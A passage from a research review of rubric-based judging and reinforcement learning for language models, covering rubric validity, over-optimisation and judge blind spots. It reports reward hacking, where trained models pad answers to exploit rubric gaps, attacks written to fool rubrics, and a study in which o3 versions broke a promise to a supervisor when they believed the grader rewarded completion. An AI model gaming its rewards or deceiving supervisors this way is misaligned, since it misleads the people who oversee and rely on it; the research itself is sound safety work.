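The judges evidently respond to rubrics, and they do worse with a bad rubric than with none. But GPT-5's ratings partly reflected how well a rubric distinguished the preferred answer from the rejected one. Choosing rubrics that favour the preferred answer is bound to improve accuracy somewhat, so the gap doesn't measure how close the rubrics are to an expert's standard.

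The results on new pairs are more convincing. After training on helpful and misleading rubrics, Qwen3-8B averaged 78.5% on four benchmarks, compared with 74.7% for a version trained to judge without rubrics. That second version reached 78.4% when given rubrics from a model four times its size. These figures support the method as a whole, but any single rubric may give the wrong reason for a judgement.

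### Rubrics as measuring instruments

Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026), in *PReMISE*, treat a rubric as part of a measuring instrument, because the same judge model measures something different when the rubric changes. In their example, a judge with a vague rubric asking for "helpful, factual, and clear" answers gives a high score to a fluent reply that invents a 60-day return period. The shop's policy allows only 30 days for electronics. They check four properties:

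- **Structure:** each criterion covers one behaviour, and it is clear when it applies.
- **Reliability:** different judge models, repeated runs and reworded criteria give similar results.
- **Preference fit:** the rubric helps a judge predict which answer people preferred.
- **Robustness:** an answer can't easily score well while violating the point of the criterion.

For each of four datasets, a model compared the answers in 1,000 preference pairs, and the differences it found were merged into about 20 criteria. On 3,000 other pairs that were not used to write the criteria, judges using them picked the preferred answer 65.0% of the time.

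One weakness of the method was that it favoured criteria that often separated the two answers, whether or not they predicted which one people preferred. Length, for example, is a good construct in Kelly's terms because it separates many pairs, but in this data people preferred the longer answer only about half the time. When Roy and colleagues instead selected criteria on which the preferred answer usually scored higher, accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to 68.6%.

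Accuracy alone can still mislead. Auto-Rubric, an earlier method with 20 criteria, had the highest average accuracy, 68.7%. But on the one dataset where the researchers checked, only 3% of its criteria, fewer than one, applied to a typical prompt, so the judges were presumably relying mostly on their own preferences. With the smallest of the three judges, even the improved *PReMISE* rubrics did worse than no rubric.

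In the robustness test, a model wrote answers meant to score highly on a criterion while violating its intent. An attack succeeded if the judge gave the answer at least 7 out of 10 and another model, which couldn't see the score, confirmed the violation. Of the nine sets of rubrics, the principles from Findeis and colleagues' method had the second-highest agreement between judges, but also the highest rate of successful attacks, at 52%. Auto-Rubric had the lowest agreement and the lowest rate of successful attacks, at 30%. High agreement doesn't rule out successful attacks, because judges can agree when they have all missed the same fault.

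Roy and colleagues then edited their criteria, for example by adding a clause about what not to reward. The edits reduced the rate of successful attacks from 46.4% to 36.0% and hardly affected agreement between judges. Accuracy on the preference pairs also barely changed, from 65.0% to 64.9%, so a developer who tested only on those pairs would have no reason to choose the safer version. The attack rates are approximate, since people agreed with only about 73% of the violations that the checking model reported.

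### A stronger test

A stronger test, like the one in *PReMISE*, should be run on cases that were not used to write the rubric. Some of those cases should also come from a different source. IBM's comparison would have ended in a tie if the researchers had used addresses from only one area.

The test also needs answers that differ in only one trait. In the earlier headache example, physicians preferred the answer that mentioned when to seek emergency care. A developer could replace that advice with harmless text of the same length, score the new answer with the rubric, and have the physician score it too. If only the physician's score drops, the rubric has missed something that matters. The developer could then restore the advice and pad the answer to twice its length. If only the rubric score rises, the rubric is rewarding length.

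Such changes can be hard to make without introducing another fault. Deleting a warning may leave an awkward gap, and the physician may mark the answer down for that instead. The developer also has to think of the trait first, so altered answers are better for checking suspected faults than for finding new ones. Unseen cases can reveal faults that nobody suspected.

The physician should score each answer before seeing the rubric's score, so that it doesn't influence them. When the two scores differ, the physician should explain why, as in a ripple-down correction. The developer could show them the wrongly scored answer beside a similar one that the rubric scored correctly, and ask what distinguishes the two. The developer should then test the resulting criterion on all the earlier cases before anyone relies on it.

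Asking an expert to approve a list of criteria is a much weaker check, because most criteria sound reasonable. People in the EvalGen study were readily pleased with the criteria the tool suggested. To test a physician's approval, a developer could add a few plausible criteria written by a layperson who hasn't seen any of the cases. If the physician says that those guided their decisions too, their approval of the other criteria is weak evidence.

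## What happens when a model is trained on the criteria

An expert system applied its rules to cases that did not change in response to them. The bacteria in a patient's blood did not adapt to MYCIN's rules, so a gap in the rules did not become more harmful over time. A policy model, by contrast, writes the answers that are scored against the criteria, and training changes those answers in whatever way raises the score. The model also gets many attempts. One of the experiments below ran for 300 rounds, each with 64 prompts and eight answers per prompt, for a total of about 154,000 answers.

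### How training enlarges a gap

Suppose a rubric for answers to patients gives points for each relevant cause, test and precaution, but none for putting emergency advice first. One answer in 100 puts that advice after a long list of causes, tests and precautions. It scores 0.9 because of the list, while the other 99 answers score 0.6.

The omission hardly matters when the rubric only ranks ordinary answers. It can mislead a judge only when exactly one answer in a pair buries the advice, which happens in 2% of random pairs. In training, the same omission grows:

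1. Occasionally an answer buries the advice and scores above average, so training makes answers like it more probable.
2. In later rounds, more answers bury the advice, and they still outscore the rest.
3. This continues until nearly every answer does it or something holds the policy model back.

During training, developers often penalize the model for moving away from its original version. If the penalty has strength β, the ideal trained model gives each answer its original probability multiplied by *e*^(score/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

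| Penalty β | Advantage of a buried answer | Share of answers that bury the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | none | 1% |
| 0.2 | 4.5 times | 4% |
| 0.1 | 20 times | 17% |
| 0.05 | 403 times | 80% |

In the last row, the average score has risen from 0.60 to 0.84, so a developer who watches only the reward would think the training had worked. The fault grew because it came with something the rubric rewards. Omitting a quality is therefore most dangerous when that quality conflicts with a listed one, as brevity does in a rubric that rewards long lists.

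### Errors among the best answers

*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to work out which scoring errors do the most harm. If β is 0.1 and scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the top-scoring tenth of the original model's answers makes up 63% of the trained model's answers, and the bottom half makes up less than 1%. Ranking poor answers in the wrong order therefore has little effect, but a rubric has to distinguish excellent answers from good ones.

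Generated rubrics were weakest at telling good answers apart. Rubrics that GPT-4.1 wrote from the prompt alone agreed with its overall preferences on 66.2% of pairs of answers from a weaker model, but only 40.3% of pairs from a stronger one. Because the researchers counted ties as errors, the second figure doesn't mean the rubrics did worse than guessing. But a rubric that gives good answers the same score can't help a model improve them.

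The remedy was to compare better examples. GPT-4.1 looked at the two answers that scored highest under the current rubric, added criteria to separate them, and repeated the process. In one medical case, two tied answers differed in whether they said that urgent imaging was needed to confirm the diagnosis. The researchers then trained Qwen3-8B-Base on each version of the rubrics. These are the results for health questions:

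| Answers compared to improve the rubric | Wins against Qwen3-8B | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.7% | 0.300 |
| One pair from a good model | 22.4% | 0.291 |
| One pair from a better model | 26.5% | 0.316 |
| Four pairs from the better model | 31.4% | 0.335 |
| Four pairs from varied strong models | 34.4% | 0.351 |

GPT-4.1 also judged the wins, which probably biased the results toward its own rubrics, but scoring with the physicians' criteria in HealthBench ranked the versions in nearly the same order. In longer training runs, models trained on the initial rubrics, or on rubrics improved with a single pair, peaked early and then declined quickly. Improving the rubrics with four varied pairs delayed the decline but did not prevent it.

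### Higher rewards for worse answers

This kind of decline, in which the reward keeps rising while quality measured another way stalls or falls, is called over-optimisation. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, tracked it by grading the same answers with two judges. GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward during training. Every 20 steps, both GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much, graded answers to a separate set of test questions.

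On hard medical questions, the score GPT-4o-mini gave Qwen3-8B rose to 72%. The score Claude gave it peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, averaging 28.2% over steps 400 to 600. On science questions, Claude's score for the model fell about 22 points from its peak. A stricter judge would give lower scores throughout, but strictness alone can't explain why Claude's scores fell while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising.

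Yang and colleagues reduced the damage by leaving out a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step, so that no single trick earned a reward every time. With half the criteria left out, Claude's late average rose from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. The peaks barely changed, and the science score still fell 16 points from its peak. Dropping similar criteria together worked better, because otherwise a near-duplicate could keep rewarding the same trick.

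A decline like this could come from a judge that misapplies the rubric or from a rubric that leaves something out. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated these two causes in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B), and checked the results with a panel of three leading models from different developers.

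To measure the training judge's errors, a three-member panel checked criteria that the judge had marked as newly met by an answer. With the weak judge in medicine, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of these early in training and 65% by the end. With the strong judge, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. The HealthBench score of the policy model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the strong judge was still improving when training ended.

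Even with the strong judge, the panel's preference depended on whether it used the rubrics. It preferred the trained model's medical answers on 85.8% of prompts when it used them, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when it did not. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

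A possible reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for containing something, while less than 9% went to avoiding faults or being verifiably correct. Listing what an answer should mention is much easier than listing all the ways it could go wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues call this evidence correlational, and they ran each training configuration only once.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) blames the weighted sum more than the criteria. A correct decision about how urgently a patient needs care may earn no more reward than a reminder to drink water, which is much easier to write. In 300 clinical cases, naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. After training, Qwen3-4B answered "My baby has a fever" with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians'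 criteria for that case, one of which was not to bury the referral in verbose text.

The researchers then changed how they combined the criteria. In the grouped versions, a group earned its points only if the answer met every criterion in it. A version with rewritten groups also cancelled a group's points if the answer had a serious fault, such as delaying urgent care. The table compares scores on HealthBench's case-specific criteria, which resemble those used in training, and on the physicians' shared criteria, which the researchers kept out of training.

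| Reward | Case-specific criteria | Physicians' shared criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, shorter answers | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Rewritten groups | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Shortening the answers alone hardly helped, so length was not the main cause. But the best version recovered less than 40% of the loss, so Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation could account for much of the rest. Points from different groups still add up, so extra material still raises the score. The effect also depends on the task. In one comparison, training with a weighted sum lowered appropriateness by 28.9 points in medicine and 11.2 in science, but raised it by 16.0 in writing. The researchers don't know why writing improved.

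### Learning what the grader rewards

A policy model can learn to write long lists because long lists have earned rewards, without knowing that a grader exists. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model has a more general tendency to act on its beliefs about what the grader rewards, even against its developer's wishes.

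The researchers used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI leaders who wanted honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Each copy then received a coding task and had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but it could complete the task only by breaking that promise.

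| Version of o3 | Broke the promise if the grader rewarded completion | Broke it if the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded. A test involving falsified reports showed a similar pattern. Across 14 coding tests, the models increasingly adopted the grader's supposed preferences, such as those about quotation marks.

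This is strong evidence about that training run, but it provides little direct evidence about rubrics. Højmark and colleagues didn't train any models on a rubric, studied the trend in only one run, and used mostly short coding tasks. They can't show whether written criteria make the tendency stronger or weaker than other rewards do.

If rubric training did produce such a model, though, adding the missing criteria might not be enough. The model could learn that graders now check for emergency advice without becoming more careful where it predicts no check. Testing it on new physician criteria might not reveal the problem, because it could infer what the new judge would reward.

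### Adding criteria during training

The big advantage of automated elicitation here is that developers can repeat it as the model's answers change. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* does this for every prompt before each training update. A language model compares eight answers from the current policy model with eight from an earlier version, one pair at a time. It lists differences that the rubric doesn't cover, turns them into weighted criteria, removes duplicates and adds about eight criteria to the rubric. Using 1,500 prompts three times each requires 36,000 comparisons, which would take an expert 3,000 hours at five minutes per comparison.

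As training makes a fault more common, it also makes the fault easier to find. At first, only 1% of answers in the invented example bury the emergency advice, so eight comparisons have a 15% chance of including a pair that differs in this way. Once 80% of answers bury it, a current answer and one from the original model would differ in this way 79% of the time. Two current answers would do so only 32% of the time, so it makes sense to keep the original model for comparison.

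The researchers trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct with rubrics that people had written, then tried adding criteria during training. AlpacaEval is a benchmark in which a judge model compares a model's answers with those of a reference model. It also reports a win rate adjusted for the judge's preference for longer answers.

| Training | Win rate | Adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0% | 28.2% |
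| Human-written rubrics | 46.4% | 28.0% |
| Plus criteria from single answers | 48.1% | 29.4% |
| Plus comparisons with the original model | 54.0% | 31.5% |
| Plus comparisons with the previous step | 55.0% | 30.4% |

Comparing answers worked better than looking at one answer at a time. But the adjustment eliminated the gain from the human-written rubrics and reduced the gain from the added criteria from about eight points to two or three. On difficult science questions with known answers, accuracy rose from 34.7% to 36.2% with human-written rubrics and to 38.1% with the added criteria.

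*QUBRIC* provides better evidence that rubric rewards can improve a model on tests that don't rely on a judge. Its policy model was trained only on general instructions, but its score on MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories that has exact answers, rose from 64.5% to 68.8%. On a Chinese legal benchmark graded by a judge model, its score rose from 54.0 to 62.8. These results come from single runs. Training with rubrics for the unrewritten prompts left the MuSR score almost unchanged at 64.7%, so the gain depended on the prompts as well as the rubrics.

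Replacing rubrics with a conventional reward model wouldn't avoid over-optimisation. When *QUBRIC* tried one, answers grew so long that the score on hard ArenaHard prompts fell from 71.0 to 25.8. A length penalty raised it to 71.4, still below the 76.5 achieved with *QUBRIC*'s rubrics.

### Faults the judge model misses

Fresh comparisons can expose a difference between two answers, but a model still has to judge which answer is at fault. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* doesn't tell the comparing model which answer is better, whereas with ripple-down rules, an expert had already rejected the program's answer before looking for a difference. A comparing model biased towards thorough answers could write a criterion that rewards the long list in our example.

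Encouragingly, the method did produce some criteria against gaming the rubric, including one that an answer "avoids over-specification and over-enumeration". The instructions probably help, since they tell the comparing model to look for answers that game the system. But a criterion doesn't help if the judge can't apply it. In the training runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, a third of the judge's errors came from accepting an answer that met only part of a criterion. The strong judge made about a seventh as many errors as the weak one, but they were the same kinds of errors. *MetaRubric* (2026) found that a judge may keep giving credit for a criterion after researchers delete the text that met it.

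*RubricArmor* looks for faults in the rubric before training starts. One model writes an answer that meets every criterion but is bad in some other way, such as correctly naming Paris as the capital of France but placing it in Asia. If a quality check confirms the fault, another step revises the rubric to catch it. Across nine test sets, these rubrics picked the better answer 77.1% of the time, compared with 72.8% when the model wrote new answers without trying to fool the rubric. Trying to fool the rubric evidently exposes gaps that ordinary comparisons miss. But Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite wrote the flawed answers, checked their quality and revised the rubrics, so any fault it doesn't detect would remain after every round.

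The most direct evidence on judges' blind spots comes from faults that researchers planted. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-4B a bonus whenever an answer had a chosen feature, such as praising itself, and also recorded the score without the bonus. The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight settings, starting between steps 68 and 478. Exploitation tended to start sooner when the feature had often accompanied good answers early in training. On HealthBench, ordinary rubric training raised the score from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1.

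This setup could answer the question about fresh comparisons. Researchers could plant a preference for self-praise in the judge, add criteria during training, and see whether any of them penalise self-praise and whether the judge enforces those that do. They should run the test once with the biased judge also making the comparisons and once with a different model making them. If only the different model catches the self-praise, making comparisons more often with the original judge won't help. A physician could also look for real blind spots by comparing a few of the highest-scoring answers from late in training with the original model's answers to the same patients.
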